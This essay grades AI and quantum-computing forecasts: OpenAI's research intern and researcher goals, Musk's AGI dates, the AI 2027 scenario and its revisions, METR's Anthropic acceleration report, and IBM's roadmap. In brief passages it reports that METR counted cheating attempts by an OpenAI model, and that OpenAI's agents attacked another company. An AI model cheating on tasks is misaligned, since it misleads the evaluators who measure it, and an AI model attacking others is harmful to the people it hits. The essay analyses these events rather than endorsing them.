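Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade, and that nobody outside the company could check the work. Its writer did not think the numbers were false, and granted that real interns need managing too.

Outside tests of OpenAI's models don't settle the question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated 11.3 hours when it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR trusts its test, according to a July 2026 report by eWeek. In eight-hour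 days, the estimates are about one and a half days and more than 33 days. "A few days" falls between them, so even an independent judge could have ruled either way on this evidence.

Research at Anthropic, a rival laboratory, better supports the idea that AI can do an intern's work. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes agents that worked on an open problem: how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and did better than human researchers. Proposing ideas is more than OpenAI's definition requires, though the agents worked on a single problem that the researchers had chosen for them.

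The claim is probably true by the definition OpenAI published. The prediction would have resolved cleanly if the company had published the same definition in October 2025, with a success rate, and let outsiders choose the tasks. For example, an evaluator could have drawn 100 three-day tasks from the company's records, given the system each written brief with no further help, and had researchers accept or reject the answers without knowing which were the AI's.

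### The researcher due in March 2028

OpenAI has more at stake in its second deadline, which is for an automated researcher. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own questions and run experiments with less human supervision. In March 2026 Pachocki spoke of a group of agents that would tackle hard problems in mathematics, biology and politics on their own, with people still setting the goals.

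Altman and Pachocki have since softened this goal. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that a later post of theirs calls for a "tandem" of humans and machines. Changing a goal before its deadline is better than reinterpreting it afterwards, because people can see the new version while the outcome is still uncertain. There may also be good safety reasons for the change. But anyone who grades OpenAI in 2028 should use the October 2025 version as well as the new one, because otherwise the company could succeed by lowering its goal.

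A missed date could also be hard to interpret. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in summer 2026 after its agents attacked another company, and Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. If March 2028 comes without an automated researcher, OpenAI could say that it could have built one but chose to wait. Testing that claim would take different evidence from checking whether OpenAI had built one.

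### Elon Musk's dates

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI in 2023, has predicted many dates for the arrival of AI that is smarter than people. These are some of the best known.

| Said in | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI becomes vastly smarter than humans | In less than five years |
| May 2022 | AGI arrives, or Musk would be surprised | By 2029 |
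| March 2024 | AI is "probably" smarter than any single human | 2025 |
| April 2024 | AI is probably smarter than the smartest human | 2025, or within two years |
| January 2026 | AI might be smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |

In 2022 Musk gave a later date than he had in 2020, but in 2024 he gave an earlier one. In January 2026, 22 months after his March 2024 prediction, his date was still a year or two away.

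The deadlines for the statements from 2020 and 2024 have passed. Keenable grades the one from March 2024 as a miss, but with low confidence, since nobody specified what "smarter" means. In late 2026, a judge would rate Musk's forecast much more favorably on mathematics than on running a restaurant. The word "probably" also allows for some misses. The two forecasts from 2024 were about nearly the same event, so they should count as roughly one failure.

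Musk can be precise about other products. He said that Tesla would have robotaxis running in Austin on June 22, 2025 with nobody in the car. The service started that day with safety drivers in the cars. Musk's critics and admirers could argue about how impressive that was, but anyone who saw the cars could tell that the prediction had failed.

### Money and inside knowledge

The obvious explanation for early dates is that they attract money, staff and attention. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* reported that Altman and Pachocki gave their dates on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported that the company was planning to spend $1.4 trillion on computing power. OpenAI later reused the figure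 of 3.1 agent-workdays in a post about how customers could get more value by spending more.

But timing like this doesn't show that anyone was insincere. A company that truly expected an AI researcher by 2028 would also raise a lot of money. The incentive to raise money also explains some of Musk's dates better than others. In 2024 xAI was raising billions of dollars, whereas in 2020 Musk had no AI laboratory of his own to fund and presented the date as a warning. Forecasters who are independent of the big laboratories can be wrong too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that by 2020 the press would be reporting the end of the deep-learning era, but GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, came out that year.

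In the leaders' favor, they see systems that the public can't, and some of them were right early. Amodei says that he and his future co-founders measured how AI improved with more computing power when a model cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, and forecast that the trend would hold up to $10 billion. In 2019, when models could barely write a coherent paragraph, they expected AI to earn billions of dollars and help people program within five years, and it did both. This is Amodei's own account, and people tend to remember their successes, but he and his colleagues did found a company on that belief.

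Inside knowledge is much more useful for predicting what a company's own models will soon be able to do than for predicting how fast banks, hospitals and small software firms will adopt them. The 90 percent forecast fits that pattern, since it was far more accurate at Anthropic than elsewhere. Amodei may have sincerely assumed that the rest of the industry worked like Anthropic, which would have produced the same error as a wish for publicity.

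He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is impressive for a forecast made five years ahead, but it is several times as long as the entire period covered by a forecast of three to six months.

How much a leader's date should change an outsider's estimate depends on how likely the leader would be to announce it even if it were wrong. Suppose you give some achievement a 20 percent chance of arriving within two years. If leaders would announce that date 90 percent of the time when it is right and 60 percent of the time when it is wrong, hearing it should raise your estimate only to 27 percent. If they would announce a wrong date just 20 percent of the time, your estimate should rise to 53 percent. People who dismiss these announcements and people who take them seriously mostly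 disagree about how likely leaders are to announce a date when it is wrong. A complete record of each leader's predictions, including the dull successes, would help to estimate that likelihood.

A company's actions can be better evidence than its leaders' announcements. In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. The reporter concluded that human internships at OpenAI would probably be scarce. Brown risks nothing by stating this preference, but if OpenAI stops hiring interns, it will lose useful work and some future staff unless the software is as good as he thinks.

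## AI 2027: a month-by-month scenario graded against events

The automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 resembles one step in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that a team of forecasters published on April 3, 2025. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over first its programming and then its research. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and in 2021 he had written a similar story about the years up to 2026. His co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander.

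In the story, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher in September. By the end of the year it has superintelligence, which is AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. "AI 2027" has two endings, one in which the company races ahead and one in which it slows down.

Each step speeds up the next. AI researchers spend much of their time programming, so an AI that codes better and faster than the best engineers lets a company test more ideas. That helps the company build an AI that can also judge which experiments are worth running, a skill forecasters call research taste. Such an AI could then improve its successors with little human help. The timetable requires much faster research. If people without AI would need five years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, doing it in six months requires research to go ten times as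 fast on average.

### What the authors expected

The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for superintelligence, but their median dates were later, which many readers missed. Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the old dates partly because "it would be annoying to change". The other authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

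Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly a 20 percent chance of things going at least that fast. By that standard, the authors thought 2027 would most likely pass without superintelligence. But they also called the scenario their "best guess" and wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note to the top of the website about the difference between the most likely year and the median.

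### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

The team dated the first step largely by extrapolating METR's time horizons, the same kind of estimate METR made for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks, mostly in programming, get longer, and usually reports the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The team mostly uses the 80 percent horizon, which is shorter because it requires more reliability.

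The horizon has grown roughly exponentially. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put its doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. To get a date from such a trend, a forecaster also has to choose the horizon $H^*$ at which AI could replace a company's programmers. If the horizon today is $H_0$ and the doubling time $d$ stays constant, the wait is

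$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

Suppose the 80 percent horizon is one hour and the required horizon is one work year, or about 2,000 hours. Reaching it takes 11 doublings, or more than six years at 210 days per doubling and about four years at 135 days.

The doublings may also keep getting shorter. An AI that matched people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches, so the curve has to bend upward at some point if such an AI is coming. When that might happen was one of the topics of an interview with Lifland, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If the first doubling takes 135 days and each one after it takes 10 percent less time than the last, even infinitely many doublings take only

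$$135\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots) = 1350 \text{ days}$$

or 3.7 years. The 2,000-hour horizon arrives after two and a half years instead of four. Requiring three work years instead of one then adds only two months to the wait, compared with seven months under steady doubling.

This makes the choice of $H^*$ matter less, but the date now depends on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling takes 5 percent less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite in 7.4 years instead of 3.7. A few years of noisy measurements aren't enough to distinguish the two rates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon would be enough to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be, and people disagree strongly about the acceleration.

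The team also published a graph of the expected horizons that contained an error. By early 2026, METR's 80 percent horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. Progress was therefore slightly ahead of schedule by the model and about a third behind by the graph. The team reported both numbers and said that if they had used their newer model in April 2025, the answer would have been in between. The original model better reflects what they believed, but a judge who wanted to hold them to what readers saw in 2025 would have to use the graph.

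### The first grading: 65 percent of the predicted pace

In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 by estimating a pace for each quantity. If they had expected a company's revenue to reach some level in six months and it took eight, for example, the pace would be 75 percent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, where the authors work, put the overall pace at about 65 percent, but individual results varied a lot.

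| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Clear growth during 2025 | About the level the authors had assumed for the start of the story |

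AI's score on the bug-fixing test rose by 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted 13. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey had also overestimated AI's performance. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion when the scenario came out to $500 billion about six months later, instead of the predicted two. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction.

Research speed-up is the most awkward result for the forecasters, because the later steps in the scenario depend on it. They said it was behind mainly because they had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start. The evidence was also poor. In a randomized trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took longer when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. In a later Anthropic survey, the median member of the technical staff reported coding twice as fast with AI. Even if that is accurate, research as a whole speeds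 up by much less, because experiments still wait for computing power.

A critic noted that, by the authors' own estimate, the speed-up was only 17 percent of what they had predicted. He argued that the 65 percent came mainly from benchmark scores and data center construction, which are weak evidence of what AI does in practice. The reply was that the revenue of the leading laboratories had since grown past the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but they can spend far more on it without AI research going any faster.

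### The same predictions at 65, 75 or 84 percent

The overall figure comes from averaging the predictions within categories such as compute and revenue, then averaging across the categories. Treating the predictions individually instead gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about compute, the computing power that companies have and use, and most of those were close to on pace. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have needed to average only 53 percent to bring the mean to 75. The authors preferred the lower figure because they were much less sure what a given amount of compute would enable AI to do than how much compute there would be. That reason is sensible, and their choice made their own forecast look worse. But they hadn't committed to an averaging method in April 2025, so readers could choose whichever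 average supported their opinion of the forecast.

The choice moves the projected dates by about a year. In the scenario, AI advances from full coding automation to superintelligence in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, which is the range the authors calculated. Dividing by 0.84 gives 25 and 39 months, or May 2027 to July 2028. The authors also expected compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in later years. Adjusting the 65 percent projection for this moved their range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

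The authors judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. For example, AI 2027 predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but that few people would use them. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, and it struggled to find users. Other predictions were too easy. One was that companies would train models to follow a written specification, which the authors admitted was already happening when the scenario came out.

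AI 2027 clearly missed on the gap between companies. It puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors estimated the real lead among the top US companies at zero to two months. A reader complained that they hadn't named the leader, and doubted that there still was one, since different companies were ahead at different things. He also gave a B or B-minus to the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", because he had taken this to mean every day or week.

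### Regrading in August, and an outside tracker

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging, and used about 75 percent as its working figure. AI may well have sped up, but the project had also dropped older predictions from its grading. Removing the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst results, would tend to raise the average, while removing the late-2025 compute predictions, which had been mostly on pace, may have lowered it. Measuring how much AI sped up between February and August would require grading the same predictions both times.

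AI 2027's authors thought their section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate, but the section on mid-2026 was less so. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges its AI companies' projects and makes computing power a priority, but the authors saw no sign of this. The scenario was about right that Chinese models would lag by six months, since one index of AI ability put the gap at about seven.

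AI 2027's biggest quantitative error was about how prominent AI would be in the public mind. The survey chosen to measure this showed no increase, although its authors felt that people were talking about AI much more. One reader trusted the survey more, and thought the authors' impression came from the kind of people they meet. Another suggestion was to leave the measure out of the pace estimate, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. That is reasonable for forecasting when AI will reach a milestone, but a grade for the whole scenario should still include the miss.

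A man in Hamburg who works on AI and has no connection to the authors runs a tracker that divides the scenario into 53 predictions. He uses AI agents to collect evidence and approves each change of status himself. In a 2026 summary he counted 14 predictions as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable.

He reported that 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51 percent, were confirmed, ahead or on track, and thought this roughly agreed with the authors' 65 percent. But his figure is a share of predictions, while theirs is the speed of progress relative to the scenario. If progress ran at 90 percent of the predicted pace, every prediction could be behind schedule. His figure would also rise to 87 percent if the "emerging" and untestable predictions were left out.

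He found that most predictions about AI's abilities came late, but several about security and government came on time or early, a difference that a single pace for the whole scenario hides. In the story, an AI becomes a very capable hacker in early 2027. About a year before then, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

### How the medians moved

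After AI 2027 was published, its authors also kept revising their forecasts. They now focus on the automated coder, a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. The automated coder arrives when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table gives each forecaster's median date. Brendan Halstead began contributing forecasts in August 2026.

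| Forecast from | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | – |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | 2027 or earlier (implied) | 2027 or earlier (implied) | 2027 or earlier (implied) |

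In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the date for full coding automation back by roughly three to five years. It attributed the shift more to improvements in the modeling, above all in how it treated AI's contribution to AI research, than to new evidence about AI. The forecasters' personal medians moved by only one or two years, partly because Lifland had never fully trusted the old model. That model had given December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he had said 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes.

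Three months later, both medians moved earlier by about a year and a half. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), new models had kept up the fast growth in METR's horizon. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80 percent horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, lowering that threshold would by itself bring the date forward by about six months. Another forecaster could have seen the same model and left the threshold at three years, because no measurement required the change.

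In August 2026 the authors added two methods, one based on company revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. They assumed that the uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means no help at all. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The wait is then

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

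which gives May 2028. The full model gave an earlier date because it also includes the effect of AI on the speed of progress.

This method doesn't require knowing what horizon an automated coder needs, but its inputs are hard to measure. If today's uplift is 1.2, the upper figure from a METR study, the simple formula gives May 2029. METR thought that study was biased downward, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part when they might have to work without it. Anthropic's surveys suggest faster growth, from an uplift of 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the 1.25 was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the increase may come from comparing different people and averages.

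All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, though such agreement is weaker evidence when the same person supplies the inputs to all three. He had guessed the inputs before calculating the dates, but the authors acknowledged that they might unconsciously have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed. Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift model before choosing some of his.

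The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. In August, Kokotajlo's 80 percent range for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### A report from inside Anthropic

The largest change followed a report published on November 5, 2026. METR had investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to the company's internal evidence. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup.

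*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is close to $2^{0.8}$. That put AI's effect on progress five months ahead of the scenario. Research speed-up had been the worst result in February, but nine months later it was the main reason to think the scenario might come true on time.

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. They define its arrival as when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Since a superhuman researcher should also be able to write the code, Lifland must have moved his median date for the automated coder at least two years earlier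 in under three months.

Several simple extrapolations support the new dates. If research taste keeps growing linearly at its recent rate, the superhuman researcher arrives in July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated point to late 2027, and reports by staff of how much faster they work point to mid-2028. The forecasters also ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the dates became later because such runs have slower growth.

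Keeping only those runs assumes that METR's central estimate is correct. If Anthropic's progress was 1.3 times the historical rate, the same conversion gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.2, and at the top of METR's range it gives 2.4. A speed-up of 1.7 was also very unlikely under the authors' model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Someone who started at 4 percent and thought the report was five times as likely to appear if the speed-up was real than if it was not should have ended at about 17 percent. Reaching 50 percent would require the report to be 24 times as likely. The authors concluded that something was wrong with their model but could not establish what.

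Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic, to avoid helping other AI developers, had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. It said that much of the removed evidence could reasonably be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain.

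Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, found the result convincing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, which is met when AI doubles the earlier rate of progress. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

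The economist Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind about what they implied. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that Anthropic had probably also given its researchers much more computing power for experiments. On one model, doubling the growth of that computing power would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Giving researchers more computing power would also be the obvious thing to do if AI had made them more productive.

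He also doubted the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported, which reached 12 times in an informal poll in October. He calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI. This assumes that working seven times as fast is worth having $7^2$, or 49, times as many people. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its latest AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. By the same rule, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

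This is a strong argument against the polls, but METR treated them as very loose evidence, so it weakens METR's own estimate less than outsiders' attempts to reconstruct it. The OpenAI figure may also be too low for this purpose, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant. Tadepalli's point about computing power is harder to dismiss, because METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large part of the explanation, but not faster growth in compute for experiments.

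### Updating or overreacting

A forecast that moves back and forth by years can look worthless, but large movements are compatible with good forecasting. Suppose someone gives an event a probability $p$ and revises it as evidence arrives. If each probability is right given the evidence at the time, the squares of all the revisions, added up until the outcome is known, will average

$$p\,(1-p)$$

In August, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50 percent chance by January 2030, which suggests roughly 20 percent for the end of 2027. If a forecaster starts at 20 percent and updates correctly, the squared changes in the probability should total 0.16 on average. A single jump from 20 to 60 percent adds 0.16 by itself, but that doesn't prove a mistake, because the total can exceed the average. If his probability then fell back to 20 percent next spring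 and rose again in the summer, overreaction would be the likely explanation.

The direction of the changes may be more informative. Forecasters who expect to move their dates earlier should do so now. Kokotajlo's medians moved earlier three times in a row in 2026, which suggests that he was reacting too slowly, but the evidence is weak because three unpredictable moves would all go the same way one time in four. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about forecasters in general in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He agreed that dates should move earlier, but thought many people were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been telling them for months. He put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under".

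Tadepalli thought people were ignoring evidence against the idea that AI was already the main source of AI progress. Google DeepMind's public models had caught up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, even though DeepMind apparently had weaker AI for its own research. If AI were already the main source of progress, DeepMind should have fallen further behind.

The December 2025 delay is a better reason for distrust than the November jump. New information about the world should change a forecast, but a delay of three to five years from modeling improvements means that the earlier result depended heavily on choices the forecasters later rejected. Their stated ranges should have been wide enough to cover such mistakes. Lifland's range, which extended to 2070, probably was, but Kokotajlo's was much narrower.

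When a reader asked whether another year of evidence should narrow the forecast range, the AI Futures Project replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up". The range could still widen if progress is slower than expected, because the remaining probability would spread over many more years.

### What would count as failure

Grading a scenario by pace can hardly ever show that it was wrong, because a slower pace only delays the predicted outcome. Superintelligence comes in 2029 at 65 percent of the predicted pace, and in 2034 at 30 percent. The authors say that a grader should first check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they haven't said how far events would have to veer.

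The storyline has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, and its timetable will have been wrong if 2028 begins without superintelligence. That would be only mild evidence against the April 2025 forecasts, which gave the timetable about a 20 percent chance. It would count more against the November 2026 forecasts. An author who gives a 65 percent chance to AI surpassing top experts before 2028 will get a Brier penalty of 0.42 if it doesn't, and an author who gives 35 percent will get 0.12.

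Those scores will count only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. In August 2026, after finding that they had been making different assumptions, the authors decided to forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically possible. This makes the forecasts clearer, but the authors are also urging companies and governments to pause. If a pause happens, the forecast for 2027 can never resolve. If companies slow down only a little, someone will have to decide whether the slowdown was "substantial", which the authors haven't defined.

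The definition of the automated coder is also hard to test, because no company will dismiss its engineers just to find out whether it would rather lose them than its AI. Surveys like OpenAI's, which ask people how many colleagues they would give up, are a partial substitute. A usable rule might have an independent evaluator question engineering managers at the leading company every six months, and count the milestone as reached when most say they would sooner give up every human programmer than all AI. Managers could still misjudge a situation they have never faced.

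The best test of the scenario may be what happens after an automated coder arrives. In February 2026 Kokotajlo thought superintelligence would follow in about one year, and Lifland thought about two. Tadepalli points out that people who expect slow progress often accept that AI could automate AI research, but doubt that this would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything else, because other fields need data that is slow to collect. METR's report has no evidence on that step. If companies had automated coders for five years without reaching superintelligence, that would be strong evidence against the scenario's central claim, even if the coders had arrived in March 2027, as in the scenario.

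## IBM's quantum roadmap and the claim of advantage by the end of 2026

The grade for *AI 2027* depends on how someone averages dozens of small predictions. IBM's predictions are much easier to check, because each one names a quantum processor and the year it will be ready. In September 2020 the company published a roadmap that scheduled a 127-qubit chip for 2021, a 433-qubit chip for 2022, and the 1,121-qubit Condor for 2023. It unveiled all three on time.

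IBM also promised quantum advantage on its machines by the end of 2026, which is harder to check. In July 2026, it announced that quantum advantage had arrived. Within weeks, three researchers had reproduced one of the results on conventional chips.

### What a named chip settles

A promise to build a named chip usually resolves cleanly. IBM either has or hasn't shown the chip by December 31, and a rival's later discovery can't change that.

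But we can learn little from the verdict on Condor about what anyone could do with the chip. Suppose a calculation needs 1,000 operations and one in 100 goes wrong. The chance of a run without errors is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004 percent, and extra qubits don't help. If only one operation in 1,000 goes wrong, the chance is 37 percent. IBM unveiled Condor together with Heron, a 133-qubit chip that made fewer errors, and researchers ran the advantage experiments of 2026 on later versions of Heron.

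The number of qubits can also be ambiguous. In November 2026 IBM announced that in 2027 it would link two Nighthawk r3 processors to make a system with "more than 1,000 qubits", a figure its Condor processor had passed in 2023. Each r3 will have 2,034 physical qubits, of which users can program 520. The linked system will therefore have 1,040 or 4,068 qubits, depending on whether the count includes those that users can't program.

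In 2022 IBM gave the name Kookaburra to a planned system with more than 4,000 qubits, due in 2025. It later dropped that plan and reused the name for a different kind of processor, due in 2026. A bet on "Kookaburra" is therefore ambiguous unless it also describes the processor.

### From Loon to Blue Jay

IBM's present plan is a milestone chain that leads to a fault-tolerant computer. IBM (2025) announced it in June of that year.

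| Processor | Due | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Loon | 2025 | Connections between distant qubits on one chip |
| Kookaburra | 2026 | One module that stores encoded information and also calculates with it |
| Cockatoo | 2027 | A link that entangles two Kookaburra modules |
| Starling | 2029 | 200 logical qubits running 100 million operations |
| Blue Jay | 2033 or later | 2,000 logical qubits running 1 billion operations |

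IBM's current roadmap gives Blue Jay's date as "2033+", so that machine can hardly be late.

IBM tackles the connections between qubits first because of the error-correcting codes it has chosen. These codes cut the overhead in physical qubits by about 90 percent, according to Constellation Research's *IBM outlines quantum computing roadmap through 2029, fault-tolerant systems*. But a single check may involve qubits that are far apart, so Loon has couplers that reach across the chip and connect each qubit to as many as six others, compared with four on Nighthawk.

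IBM unveiled Loon in November 2025, along with a faster decoder. A decoder is a conventional circuit that works out from the checks which errors have probably occurred, and it has to finish before new errors pile up. Tom's Hardware's *IBM unveils new 120 qubit processor and software stack* reports that IBM's decoder took less than 480 nanoseconds, a result the company said came a year ahead of schedule. IBM's *The future of computing is quantum-centric* (2026), a March version of the roadmap, still listed a prototype decoder among the goals for 2026. Both statements can be true, since a fast enough decoder also has to work with a real processor.

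Kookaburra is the next test, and IBM had apparently not delivered it by early December 2026. In August IBM (2026) reported that it had joined and cooled two refrigeration modules that will hold linked chips. In that announcement and another in October, IBM described its progress as "on course" but did not mention Kookaburra. Its main hardware news in November was about Nighthawk, part of a separate line of processors for use before fault-tolerant machines are available.

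Less than four weeks then remained, enough time for an announcement. If IBM showed the chip on December 20 and published measurements in the spring, it would have kept its June 2025 promise of a processor "expected in 2026", but not its March 2026 promise that Kookaburra would demonstrate a working module. The Quantum Insider's *Engineering Fault Tolerance* (2025) calls Kookaburra the first fault-tolerant module, and only measurements could show whether that is true.

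A short delay to Kookaburra would matter mostly because Cockatoo needs two working Kookaburra modules by the end of 2027. If each of the three steps, Kookaburra, Cockatoo and Starling, has an 80 percent chance of being on time provided the earlier ones were, the chance that all three are on time is 51 percent. Starling could still arrive in 2029 after a late Kookaburra if IBM has left some slack in its schedule. Starling is also a far larger step than the early ones. Nighthawk r2, which IBM introduced in September 2026, runs circuits of a little more than 7,500 operations, and Starling has to run circuits about 13,000 times as long.

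### Two versions of the advantage promise

IBM has worded its prediction about quantum advantage in at least two ways. In a 2025 video about its roadmap, IBM said it believed that "the first demonstrations" would happen on its computers by the end of 2026. In November 2025, according to a copy of the announcement on SemiWiki, it anticipated that "the wider community" would confirm the first cases of verified advantage by the same date. IBM and its partners can produce a demonstration themselves, but the second version also requires other researchers to confirm it.

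The definition of advantage changed too. The Quantum Insider's *IBM Reveals New Quantum Processors, Software and Algorithm Advances* (2025) quotes the November 2025 definition, which required a quantum computer to outperform "all classical-only methods" on some problem. When IBM announced success on July 30, 2026, the standard was beating "leading classical simulation methods" while giving reasons to trust the answer. An experiment can meet the later standard because it doesn't require ruling out classical methods that nobody has invented yet, which no experiment can do.

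IBM and several partners set up a public website, the Quantum Advantage Tracker, where researchers post quantum results and others try to match them with ordinary computers. In a blog post earlier in 2026, also titled *Quantum Advantage Tracker*, IBM predicted that advantage "will not come from a single announcement". But on July 30 Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, announced, "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era."

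### The three papers of July 2026

He based this on three papers, which PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026) compares in detail.

| Team | Task | Qubits | Ordinary computers | How the team checked its result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and the University of Chicago | Draw random samples from the output of a complicated circuit | 70, plus 27 to detect errors | Would take infeasibly long, by the team's estimate | Measured an easier version, then calculated how much worse the hard one could be |
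| Qedma, with RIKEN and BlueQubit | Simulate a magnet under a regularly repeating force | Up to 74 | No tested method reliably reproduced the late stages at 74 qubits | Exact calculations up to 35 qubits, and a partial repeat on another company's machines |
| Algorithmiq | Simulate how information spreads through a disordered material | 56 | Several methods gave conflicting answers | Repeated the experiment under five noise settings |

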